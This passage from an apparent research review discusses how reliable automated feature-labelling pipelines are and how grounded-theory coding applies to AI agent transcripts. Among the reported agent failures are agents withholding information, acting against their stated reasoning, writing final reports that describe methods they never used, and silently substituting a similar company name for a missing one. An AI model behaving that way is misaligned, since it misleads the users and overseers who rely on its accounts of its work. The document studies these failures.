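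Part of this may be specific to their pipeline. If each feature gets its own random examples, lucky and unlucky sets should largely cancel out over a couple of hundred features. But Pythia's average simulation score varied from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and the five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus. Chance would be unlikely to produce the same order on two different models, so something common to all the features in a draw probably shifted the scores. Their published simulation prompt also specifies one number per excerpt, although they define simulation by token, so each score may come from very few predictions.

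A shift common to all features would lower the intraclass correlation even if every feature kept its rank. It would not change the top-ten lists, so the evidence that rankings are unstable still holds for this pipeline.

Low reliability between corpora can also arise because some features are specific to one domain. A feature for source code should score differently on Wikipedia, and van der Ben and colleagues warn against treating such features as badly scored. One feature had labels about bacteria and disease on three corpora and about computer viruses on source code. Its simulation scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, and each label suited its corpus. But the top-ten lists by simulation score also overlapped no more than chance between the two collections of general web text, which domain-specific features can't easily explain.

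The paper proposes a minimum checklist for anyone who publishes such scores:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

For the last item, the researchers suggest repeating the pipeline with new draws and treating an intraclass correlation below 0.5, or a top-feature overlap of less than twice chance, as a warning. The checklist omits the scorer, which they held fixed, although they cite earlier work showing that it affects scores. Reporting the scorer and both prompts would also make sense.

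### Scoring without reading the label

Repeating a pipeline can't reveal a flaw that affects every run equally. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such a flaw by testing how well simple rules could score while ignoring both the label and the text.

The main test used fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in active excerpts and 3.6 in inactive ones. Within a run, every inactive excerpt had the same number of marks. Chen therefore tested a rule that took this number as input and classified an excerpt as active whenever its number of marks was different. The rule achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels.

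Knowing the number is a large advantage, so Chen also tried rules that don't use it. One labels the excerpts with the most marks in the run "inactive". Another uses only a single excerpt and labels it "active" if its marks form one unbroken block.

| Method | GPT-2 small (1,001 runs) | Gemma 2 2B (27 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that read the label | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| Counting marks, with the number for inactive excerpts supplied | 0.969 | 0.981 |
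| Counting marks, without that number | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| Looking for one unbroken block | 0.924 | 0.730 |

Chen found the last two rules after looking at the data, so their scores are optimistic. But in a preregistered test on 500 new GPT-2 features, counting without the number still scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. For Gemma, there were too few runs to tell whether that rule was better, and the block rule did worse than the models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a version of the software that reproduces the stored order of the excerpts in every run.

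Simulation can have a similar flaw. In Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 examples, each excerpt is 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the activating excerpts peak on the ninth token. Predicting a peak there regardless of the text gives an average correlation of 0.73.

A rule can exploit these clues, but the scorers may not have. To find out, Chen gave active and inactive excerpts the same patterns of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance level. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, had apparently not relied on the marks, because its score changed by only 0.001.

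Chen concludes that we can learn little about a label from the level of its score on these data, but does not show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. In a preregistered comparison of 49 features, scores on the stored excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with scores on newly cut ones. The one published difference between dictionaries that Chen could recheck hardly changed without the mark clues.

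This is only weak reassurance about other rankings. When Chen planted a position clue in about half of the features, the test for harm to rankings missed it in all 200 trials.

The newly cut excerpts also provide some of the best evidence for automated scores. Chen varied where the peak fell and gave the scorer, a commercial model called Jev, either a feature's real label or another feature's label. The average correlation was 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with the swapped ones. Any pipeline could easily include this check. Chen also recommends publishing the scorer's score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the label.

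### Good scores for random networks

Even a scorer that relies entirely on the label can give high scores to features that reflect nothing the network learned. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

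In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer network. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the representation of every token with fresh noise each time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance, which shows that they do drop when there is no pattern to find.

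A random network preserves some of the patterns in its input text. If an SAE trained on such a network finds a feature that is active on "Tuesday", the label "the word Tuesday" will predict the feature's activity very well.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even in later layers. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, which would be expected if later features represent more abstract concepts. Fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference, so the researchers recommend measuring abstractness separately.

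The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested also scored almost as well as fully trained ones. Training could still change the rest of each SAE, which helps explain the result. In one version, the directions were random but the SAE learned when to activate each feature, so a feature could still respond to recognisable text. In another, the directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could come from training.

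Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, yet reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can therefore miss most of the real directions and still score well on a standard measure of reconstruction.

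### The case for the pipelines

Researchers still have no practical way to do without automated labels. To search a dictionary of millions of features for "deception", a researcher needs some label on every feature. A rough label is enough to shortlist a feature, and a person can then read its examples properly. Van der Ben and colleagues don't want to abandon the pipelines, because no other current method can label features on this scale.

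A pipeline can also give every feature the same instructions, and other researchers can rerun it with one thing changed. That is how they found the problems with draws, corpora and marks. Researchers couldn't test a human annotator in quite the same way, because an annotator who read the same feature five times would remember the earlier readings.

Costs have fallen partly because detection and fuzzing require less work from the scorer than predicting a number for every token. Researchers have also trained cheaper models for the job. For example, Heap and colleagues report that Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring labels.

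Automated judgements agree well with human ones on some tasks. In the 40-feature study by Liu and colleagues, the system rated how each feature connects its inputs to its outputs, and its ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those of two researchers. Its pass or fail verdicts matched one researcher's on 95% of the features and the other's on 92.5%. The sample was deliberately mixed, which probably made agreement easier. On a larger set, two language models agreed on 80% of pass or fail verdicts.

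These people and models judged finished interpretations. In their work on attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues still found people more reliable than models at writing labels.

### What a score shows about a label

A high score means only that one scorer could use the label to predict activity on one set of excerpts. Very different labels for the same feature can score well. van der Ben and colleagues describe an Apertus feature that received a different label on each of four corpora: headings, physical properties, attributing statements to people, and assembly code. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. At most one of these labels can be a good general description of the feature, and perhaps none is.

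A low score is also ambiguous. The label may be wrong, the scorer may have misapplied a correct label, the sampled examples may have been unrepresentative, or the feature may have several meanings that no short phrase could cover.

If a pipeline gives AK's label "bad news" a detection score of 0.90, AK can learn more by scoring a few other labels on the same excerpts. If "apologies" also gets 0.90, AK needs harder excerpts to distinguish between the two candidates. If a label from an unrelated feature gets 0.85, most of the score has little to do with bad news. If "bad news" falls to 0.70 on a new draw of excerpts, AK needs more draws before quoting any number.

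## Grounded theory tried on the transcripts of AI agents

Automated explanation pipelines skip most of the steps of grounded theory. The researchers who have tried those steps most fully on AI data studied agents rather than features. An agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or code editor.

### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several agents share a task, often in roles such as programmer and tester. Six experts read 150 transcripts from five of these systems. They tagged failures with open codes, compared the codes across systems, wrote memos, and grouped the codes into types. They stopped when they judged that further reading produced nothing new.

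Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this. The transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines, so the experts must have skimmed much of the text. If they divided the transcripts evenly and read each one once, 20 hours would allow 48 minutes per transcript, or about five lines a second.

The result is a list of 14 types of failure in three groups, called MAST:

| Group | Types, with their share of all failures found |
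|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task instructions (11.8%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); disobeying an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
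| Checking the work | Incorrect checking (9.1%); no checking or incomplete checking (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages come from a larger set of 1,642 transcripts, which OpenAI's o1 model labelled using the finished list. When o1 had only the definitions, its agreement with human experts was 0.58 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Adding examples that people had labelled raised kappa to 0.77, but o1 still missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked.

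The procedure falls short of grounded theory in some respects. Cemri and colleagues claim saturation but publish no count of new codes per batch. They also call their initial selection of a varied set of systems "theoretical sampling", but Glaser and Strauss used that term for choosing new data to test existing categories.

A more serious problem is that they concentrated on failures that better system design, coordination or checking might fix, then concluded that many failures come from the system's design rather than the limits of individual agents. That may be true, but they were likely to reach this conclusion given the failures they selected, a problem Glaser would have called forcing.

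### How the annotators reached agreement

To make the definitions usable by other people, three annotators independently labelled five transcripts drawn at random from the original collection, then argued about their disagreements and revised the list. They did this three times, with about ten hours of discussion in total, and report an average kappa of 0.88 for the final rounds.

That agreement score is less impressive than it looks. The annotators could delete or merge any type they kept arguing about, which raises agreement without making anyone better at spotting the failure. They also stopped when agreement was high, and with five transcripts per round, a high score may be partly luck. The annotators had also just negotiated the definitions they were applying, and no one new tried applying the written version.

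Fifteen transcripts are also too few to test the rare types. In a separate set of 400 transcripts, o1 found withheld information in only two. At that rate, there is a 93% chance that 15 transcripts contain no example, in which case the kappa is no evidence that people can recognise one.

The definitions may also fit those 15 transcripts better than they fit others. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes criteria drift, a problem named by Shankar and colleagues in 2024, in which graders adjust their standards as they work, partly in response to the particular outputs they are grading.

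A later round was a fairer test because annotators applied the finished list, unchanged, to transcripts from two systems not used to develop it. Kappa was 0.79, which suggests that the definitions work beyond the cases used to develop them. But the researchers released only 21 transcripts from all their agreement studies, which leaves about six for this round.

### Fixed categories and other hand-made lists

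In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built a similar test into their procedure. Three annotators wrote a short memo on every failure in a transcript, then identified the first one from which the agent never recovered. Once new transcripts seemed to yield no new kinds of failure, the researchers froze their nine categories and applied them to the remaining transcripts, including 45 from other researchers' collections. On 30 transcripts that all three annotators labelled, the average kappa was 0.89. Annotating all 170 transcripts took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes each.

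Freezing the categories means that later transcripts can provide evidence against them. But the annotators had to assign each decisive failure to exactly one of the nine categories, with no "none of these" option, so they would probably have put a new kind of failure in the closest category.

Thirty-five of the 45 outside transcripts came from the MAST collection, so the two teams shared some data but still produced different lists. Cemri and colleagues have a group for breakdowns between agents, while Barke and colleagues have categories such as misreading a tool's output. Braun and Clarke's view of themes would predict this difference, because one team asked how a system breaks down and the other asked which error made the task fail.

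The longest of these lists concerns agents that carry out scientific research. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 transcripts and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Three experts reached a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds of labelling and revision on a sample of 50 transcripts. They agreed more easily when a failure left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the final report, than when they had to judge how well an agent had reflected on its own work. The paper's main conclusion, that agents lack the ability to check and question their own work, therefore rests partly on the kind of judgement that the experts found hardest to make consistently.

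In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, a language model drafted the annotations for 1,794 transcripts. Two people then independently reviewed each draft and decided the final labels. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94. Because both reviewers started from the same draft, some of this agreement may reflect the model's mistakes that neither corrected.

### Automating the whole method

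Language models have also taken over the coding itself. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), five models did the open coding and shared a codebook, and people worked with them on the later stages. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, went further and automated every stage. Their system, AutoTraceGT, consists of four agents:

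1. The open coder reads one transcript at a time, in stretches of up to 50 messages. It gives each episode a code of two to five words, a quotation as evidence, and a memo.
2. The axial coder takes a batch of 30 coded transcripts, groups the codes into categories, and describes how the categories are related.
3. The manager compares these categories with the existing codebook. It adds each new category, merges it with an old one, splits a category, or flags a problem, and it records every action and the reason in a revision log.
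4. The theoretical coder works only from the finished codebook and the log. It picks a core category and writes an account of why agents succeed or fail.

The instructions for open coding resemble Strauss's advice to beginners. If a system asks for the same directory three times, "requests directory listing repeatedly" is a bad code because it only describes the action. A good code is "re-examines same ground without advancing", which could apply to many other cases. The instructions also ban technical terms such as "hallucination", which might tempt the coder to apply a familiar diagnosis.

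The first three agents process new batches until additions make up less than 20% of the manager's actions in two consecutive rounds. Lu and colleagues say they used more than 7,500 transcripts from six collections, but the collections in their table add up to 6,180. Each codebook needed far fewer. The three examples with reported costs took three to six batches, or 90 to 180 transcripts, and cost between $0.74 and $1.91 each.

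They compared the system's codebooks with lists of failure types experts had made from the same kinds of task, to see whether the system finds what people find. Recall is the share of the experts' types that the codebook covers, and precision is the share of the codebook's categories that match an expert's type. The last column gives the recall of a simpler method, in which the same model read as many transcripts as it could take in at once and wrote a codebook in one pass.

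| Task | Transcripts | Recall | Precision | Recall, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld) | 100 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| General questions, many needing web research (GAIA) | 50 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 54.5% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 50 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 63.6% |

These percentages cannot be simple shares of the categories listed in the paper. For example, the experts had 15 types for the household tasks, and 75% of 15 is not a whole number. AutoTraceGT produced more categories than the one-pass method on every task (20 versus 10 for the household tasks), and a longer list has more chances to match something.

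GPT-5, a language model, determined what counted as a match. Two graduate students checked 100 of its decisions. Their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.66 and 0.76, and their agreement with each other was 0.74. In seven of the eight cases where both students disagreed with the model, they saw a match that it had rejected. If anything, the model was probably too strict, so it is unlikely to have inflated the recall.

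The codebooks may be better than their precision figures suggest, because the experts' lists could have gaps. One category missing from those lists covers agents that announce a change of plan and then carry on as before. The students judged all 17 unmatched categories to be real behaviours, and both counted 14 as failures. However, they worked from excerpts and memos that the system had produced, and approving a finished category is easier than arriving at it independently.

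Lu and colleagues also tried using AutoTraceGT's codebook to predict from the first half of a new transcript whether the agent would eventually fail. For comparison, they had a model write a codebook from a few example transcripts, without the grounded-theory procedure. With all four language models they tried, AutoTraceGT's codebook gave better predictions on software tasks but worse ones on customer-service tasks, so the grounded-theory procedure doesn't reliably produce more useful categories.

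### Did AutoTraceGT reach saturation?

Lu and colleagues present the falling number of additions to the codebook as evidence of saturation. But they told the manager to merge a new category with an old one whenever the two are compatible. As the codebook grows, there are more old categories that a new one could be merged with, so additions could become rarer even if the transcripts still contained something new.

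The revision log shows how much one category can absorb. In the software tasks, "edit application errors" began with nine supporting codes and had 84 by the tenth version of the codebook. By then the manager had merged ten proposed categories into it, including ones for edits to the wrong file, duplicate insertions and broken syntax. GPT-5's instructions for judging matches include a sensible test for telling two failures apart, which is whether a fix for one would also fix the other. A syntax checker would not stop an agent from editing the wrong file, so by that test this should probably have been at least two categories. The log does let an outsider find such a merger and object to it.

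Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the manager's instruction to prefer merging by rerunning the later stages on the software tasks without it. Additions made up 12.9% of the manager's actions on average, compared with 12.5% before, so the instruction does not seem to explain why additions were rare. But the new codebook had 26 categories instead of 20. Some of the extra six may have come from further reading, because the rerun ignored the stopping rule. This single run suggests that the instruction affects how finely the codebook divides behaviour more than it affects when the process stops.

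The 20% threshold is also generous. A manager that takes 30 actions in a round can add five categories and still meet it. Most runs ended well below the threshold, with a median of 5.6% across 12 runs on the software tasks. But when the researchers lowered it to 10%, one of the models needed an average of seven more batches, or 210 more transcripts.

Lu and colleagues found that repeated runs on different transcripts produced similar codebooks, as did the four models. But all four models came from OpenAI and may miss the same things. When the researchers used a Google model on the software tasks, the median codebook had only 11 categories. A codebook can stop changing because that particular coder can't find anything more. Lu and colleagues accept that their rule differs from saturation in qualitative research, and recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

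In the main experiments, the researchers also drew batches at random instead of using theoretical sampling, in which the current codebook guides the choice of transcripts. They tried theoretical sampling in a side experiment. It left fewer rare categories in the codebook but took longer to reach the stopping point, so they kept the random draws.

### Reading by hand

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, had less success with automation. Roig tried several language models and ways of organising the work. They produced plausible patterns and even cited particular transcripts, but the findings were not always confirmed when Roig checked them carefully. Lu and colleagues' system, AutoTraceGT, has to quote evidence for every code, which might help it avoid this problem. Their human checks don't settle whether it does, because they covered only category definitions and the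 17 unmatched categories, not a random sample of codes.

Roig analysed 900 transcripts by hand, 30 for each of three models on each of ten office tasks. Roig started without fixed categories and studied one model at a time, checking whether patterns found in later models had also appeared in earlier ones. The analysis produced four broad patterns: acting on guesses instead of checking, substituting something plausible for missing information, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down under heavy loads or repeated errors. In one case, a model could not find a company in a database, so it answered the question about a company with a similar name.

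Close reading also turned up a fault in the test. When there was no revenue to report, one model wrote "null" instead of 0, and the scoring software marked it wrong. Roig partly blames the instructions, which didn't specify the format. A coder that accepted the pass or fail verdict would have recorded this as the agent's error.

Software teams often do a smaller version of the same work, called error analysis. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025, updated September 2026) describes a process in which an expert in the product's subject reads at least 30 transcripts and writes free-form notes on what went wrong, usually the first failure in each. The expert then groups the notes into categories and counts them. An AI agent can then search for similar failures in a varied pool of about 100 transcripts, while the expert accepts or rejects its suggestions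 until new ones stop changing the list.

The expert has to read the first transcripts without a model's help because its early suggestions could bias what the expert notices. Husain and Shankar's longer guide, *AI Evals*, gives the example of users who complain about "lag". A model might label these complaints "performance issues", and the team would never learn that users repeatedly complain about slow responses.

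Most of the studies above relied on several annotators, but Husain and Shankar prefer a single trusted expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". One person can decide quickly and apply the same standard throughout. If a company needs several annotators, *AI Evals* recommends that they label the same examples independently before discussing them, and that an expert settle any remaining disagreements.

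This advice comes from experience with clients and students and is offered as opinion, not universal truth. It suits a team that wants to fix its most common problems quickly, but it can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, although a varied sample and a targeted search may do better.

### Transcripts and features as data

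Transcripts are easier to code than a feature's activating examples because they contain apparent reasons for the agent's behaviour. If an agent writes that it can't find a company and will use the closest name instead, the reader gets a possible explanation along with the behaviour. Activating examples are snippets from different writers that don't explain why the feature activates on them, so AK had to infer what a rejection letter had in common with an apology for a broken lamp.

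The reasons an agent gives in a transcript can still mislead, as MAST's category for acting against stated reasoning shows. Fei and colleagues found that some failures leave no trace in an agent's final report, which may describe a method the agent never used. A language model that saw only the transcript agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.53. An agent that could also inspect the code, data and logs, and that followed more detailed instructions, reached 0.75. The passages on a feature page are also only part of the evidence, as the experiment by Goel and colleagues showed.

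An agent's transcript usually comes with an outcome, so a coder can start by asking what went wrong. A feature has no such outcome, but its activation is measured on every token, and an annotator can test a label on new text in seconds. Testing a diagnosis of an agent takes longer. Cemri and colleagues thought that some failures in ChatDev, a simulated software company, arose because junior agents ended discussions too early. They rewrote the roles so that only senior agents could end discussions, and told the agents that check the work to look harder for special cases. The success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25% to 34.4%, which is three more tasks. With so few tasks and two changes at once, this is weak support for the diagnosis, and a much less clean experiment than switching a feature off.

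Relying on a single expert works less well for labeling a network's features. A mental health expert has some authority to decide what counts as a bad answer from a therapy chatbot, because the chatbot is supposed to meet that expert's standard. Nobody has comparable authority over what a feature responds to, so one annotator can still write a first label, but researchers have to test it on the network to find out whether it is right.

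Coding transcripts and labeling features also differ in scale. Cemri and colleagues got 14 categories from 150 transcripts, and anyone can now apply them to thousands more. An annotator who reads 150 passages for one feature gets one label, and has to start again with the next feature. Grounded theory may therefore be more practical if the researcher treats each feature as a case, the way these studies treat each transcript. At the pace of Barke and colleagues, reading 170 random features would take 62.5 hours. The researcher could use the first hundred to develop a codebook of the kinds of feature in a dictionary, then freeze it and apply it to the rest, this time with "none of these" as an option.

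## Dividing the work between people and language models

Reading a few hundred features can produce a good codebook, but it leaves most of a dictionary without labels. Language models can label the rest, so researchers have to decide which parts of the work people should still do. The table compares human coding with automated pipelines. Its figures come from studies of different networks, and a few come from agent transcripts, so small differences mean little.

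| | People | Automated pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Usually tens or hundreds of features per study, though online workers described about 20,000 neurons in image networks | About 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL; later versions can handle millions of features |
| Cost per feature | 30 seconds and eight cents for a quick description; careful readers took 22 minutes per agent transcript | The explainer reads 320 tokens of examples in a basic pipeline; the agent built by Liu and colleagues uses 758,000 tokens in all |
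| Finding the unexpected | Roig noticed that the scoring software had marked a reasonable answer wrong | AutoTraceGT proposed 17 categories that experts' lists lacked, and two students judged all of them real |
| Stability on repetition | Two people's scores for 40 features had a correlation of 0.87, but free descriptions of the same image neuron often differed | Intraclass correlations from −0.08 to 0.35 after a new draw of examples |
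| Traceability | Good if the annotator keeps memos; *circuit-tracer* stores labels but not the reasons for them | Software can save every prompt and output, but Neuronpedia had not kept the marks that Chen needed |
| Typical errors | Naming the topic and missing the grammar; finding patterns in random directions | Labels that are too broad or too narrow; "references to coffee" for a feature also active on "coffin" |
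| What counts as success | A second reader agrees, or can follow how the label came about | The label predicts activity on excerpts that the explainer has not read |

People and pipelines use different measures of success, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. A prediction test can expose a wrong label that two readers agree on, and a person who sees "coffin" among the examples will reject the label "references to coffee".

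### How well do language models code human data?

Researchers who study people have begun to measure how well language models can code interviews and comments. In *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) mapped what such systems attempt by rating 69 papers that automate qualitative analysis and 231 studies by human researchers on two four-step scales. The steps of the first scale are describing the material, sorting it into categories, inferring what it implies, and reinterpreting it with an outside theory. The second scale classifies the structure reported in each study as a static map, a sequence of stages, a set of causes, or a system with feedback.

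Most automated systems produced static maps or sequences, and few went beyond categories. Most human studies inferred unstated meanings or applied a theory. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pi and colleagues kept only computational papers that propose a new tool, whereas the human studies were meant to explain something. Pi and colleagues hypothesize that models are fairly reliable at the lower levels and make more mistakes at the higher ones.

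A feature label such as "apologies" belongs at the lower levels because it sorts passages and is not a causal claim, unlike "The model uses this feature to decide on a rejection." If Pi and colleagues are right, language models are better suited to writing labels than to explaining what a feature is for.

Language models can struggle even with simple sorting. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) replaced one of four human coders with language models. The coders worked on 263 comments from students who had looked for security flaws in short pieces of code. They used nine codes to record, for example, whether a comment named a variable, described a possible attack or expressed doubt. The models could see the other coders' work, and the final test excluded comments that people had disagreed on.

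With the most detailed prompt, the average kappa was 0.26 for GPT-5, 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.61 for Qwen3-Max. Human coders and their reviewers reached 0.93 to 0.98, depending on the code. Adding definitions of the codes raised the models' average from 0.37 to 0.42, and further examples and clarifications made little difference.

The models often coded comments based on particular words rather than what the student meant. GPT-5, for instance, treated every use of "vulnerable" as a positive case. With one prompt, it also marked every comment as naming a variable or method, and giving every comment the same code produces a kappa of 0, however often that code is right.

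These figures probably overstate the gap between people and models. The human reviewers were checking codes that a colleague had already assigned, which makes agreement easier. The models had to fill in a whole spreadsheet at once through a chat window, and all four date from 2025.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* that careful instructions help. They used 72 interviews with maths teachers, which two experts had scored from 0 to 2 on four themes, such as whether the teacher understood how two quantities change together. They developed the prompt on 12 interviews, then had GPT-4.1 score the other 60 under eight conditions.

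Kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 with a first-draft prompt, and from 0.49 to 0.61 after the researchers clarified the rules and examples. Asking the model to reason in four steps raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60 with the refined prompt, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 with the draft. Taking a majority vote over ten runs made little difference overall. People can use split votes to choose which scores to check, although Tang and colleagues don't report how often split votes were wrong.

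The refined prompt had a kappa of 0.74 on the five interviews used to test drafts, but 0.49 on the 60 new ones. Five interviews give only a rough estimate, and the researchers had chosen the prompt partly because it did well on them. A feature-annotation prompt that reproduces human labels for a few familiar features may likewise do much worse on the rest of the dictionary.

In both studies, people wrote the codebook and the models only applied it, so the results don't show whether a model can come up with good codes.

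### The objection to AI in reflexive analysis

Some qualitative researchers would object even to a model that always agreed with human coders. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries. It argues that methods such as reflexive thematic analysis require a researcher who reflects on their own subjective point of view, so using generative AI contradicts these methods.

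Glessmer (2026), who welcomed the letter, lists its three objections to generative AI: it cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by humans, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content. Better accuracy would not address the first two. In a later post, Glessmer quotes Braun and Clarke as rejecting "the notion that coding can ever be accurate".

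Critics of the letter mostly object to its scope. Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* quotes the letter's claim that generative AI is "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis" and objects that this leaves no room for safeguards. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also opposes a categorical ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that total rejection could isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere.

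Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's main concerns but does not think they justify rejecting every use of generative AI. Greenhalgh separates analysis led by AI from practices led by people, and asks who has authority over the interpretation. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, add that "generative AI" covers many models, including open ones that researchers can configure. They suggest that a researcher analyse part of the data without the model and then compare the two readings.

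A feature label can be checked for accuracy by testing whether it predicts which passages activate the feature, so the claim that coding can never be accurate does not apply to feature labels. In *Interpretivism and AI*, the sociologist Carrie Friese (2026) distinguishes measuring meaning from interpreting it. She accepts measurement but objects when researchers call it interpretation. By her distinction, testing a label against activations is measurement, while the letter was about interpretation.

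Part of the objection still applies. Researchers can't decide how to word labels or group features from activations alone, because the best choice depends on what the labels are for. Letting a language model choose would still risk forcing human concepts onto a network, since the model learned its concepts from human writing. Pi and colleagues warn that models can produce plausible but wrong accounts even of operational logs, and that fluent text can make analysts less critical. The letter's environmental objection applies whatever the model is analysing.

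These points favour letting people write the categories and models apply them, with tests on the network to show whether each label fits.

### A procedure for 16,384 features

Suppose a team wants to label all 16,384 features in a dictionary. At ten minutes per feature, one reader would need about 2,730 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Online workers who described image neurons spent 30 seconds on each. At that pace the labeling would take 137 hours, but the workers' descriptions often differed. The plan below is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole.

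| Stage | Choices | Reading time | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two people code 200 features | Draw the features at random and read them separately; write the codebook from the first 100 and test it on the second 100 | 67 hours | The readers often disagree on the second 100, or often need "none of these" |
| 2. A model labels the other 16,184 | Put the codebook and examples from the first 100 in the prompt; keep the second 100 out of it | None | On the second 100, the model agrees with the readers far less than they agree with each other |
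| 3. Software scores the labels | Use new excerpts, include near-misses, and repeat with a new draw | None | Labels taken from other features score almost as well |
| 4. One person rereads 200 features | Take 100 at random and the 100 with the worst scores; write a label before looking at the model's | 33 hours | The worst-scored labels are no worse than the random ones |
| 5. The team revises the codebook, then repeats stages 2 and 3 | Have one person check another 100 random features | 17 hours | The share of wrong labels does not fall |

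One round takes about 117 hours of reading, or 4% of the time needed to read everything, though discussion and writing the codebook would add to this.

The codebook would list kinds of feature, such as those that respond to a single word, a topic or a grammatical form, and give each a definition and an example that almost fits but doesn't. It would also set rules for wording, such as when a label may use "related to". The team should log each change and the reason for it.

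A sample of two hundred features is enough to find the common kinds but not the rare ones. A kind that makes up 1% of the dictionary has a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample, and a kind that makes up 0.1% has an 82% chance. If ten kinds appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 5% of the dictionary (800 features) belongs to kinds the readers haven't seen.

The number of tokens used in the second stage depends on the pipeline. Ten 32-token excerpts for each remaining feature come to about 5 million tokens. Repeating a 3,000-token codebook in every prompt would add about 49 million. The agent built by Liu and colleagues would use far more, so the team might reserve it for features that support a published claim or a safety monitor.

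In the fourth stage, the team should keep the two sets of 100 apart. The team can use the random set to estimate how accurate the labels are overall. If ten of those 100 labels are wrong, the true share of wrong labels is probably between 5.5% and 17.4%, or about 900 to 2,800 of the model's labels. The worst-scored set can't be used for that estimate, but it is useful for finding features with several meanings and kinds of feature missing from the codebook. If the low scores are mostly noise, rereading those features is no better than picking more at random.

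*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that supports a similar routine for the logs of AI products. A person annotates records while an AI agent updates the list of failure types, checks earlier records for each new type, and chooses what the person should read next. Choosing examples this way resembles theoretical sampling, and might find rare kinds of feature faster than random sampling.

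### When a simple classifier will do

A team that already knows which concept it wants probably doesn't need any of this. If AK only wants to detect rejection letters, AK can collect letters that do and don't contain a rejection and train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations directly. One of the simplest methods is called difference in means:

w = average activation for rejections − average activation for other letters

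Software classifies a new letter by multiplying each number in the letter's activation vector by the matching number in w and adding up the results. A high total suggests that the letter is a rejection.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with methods such as difference in means and prompting on sets of 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Difference in means was among the best at detecting a concept. Prompting was the best at steering, which means getting the model to include a concept in its answer. SAEs were not competitive at either task. However, the concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE features, so a feature with an inaccurate description could look useless for steering even if it had a strong effect on something else.

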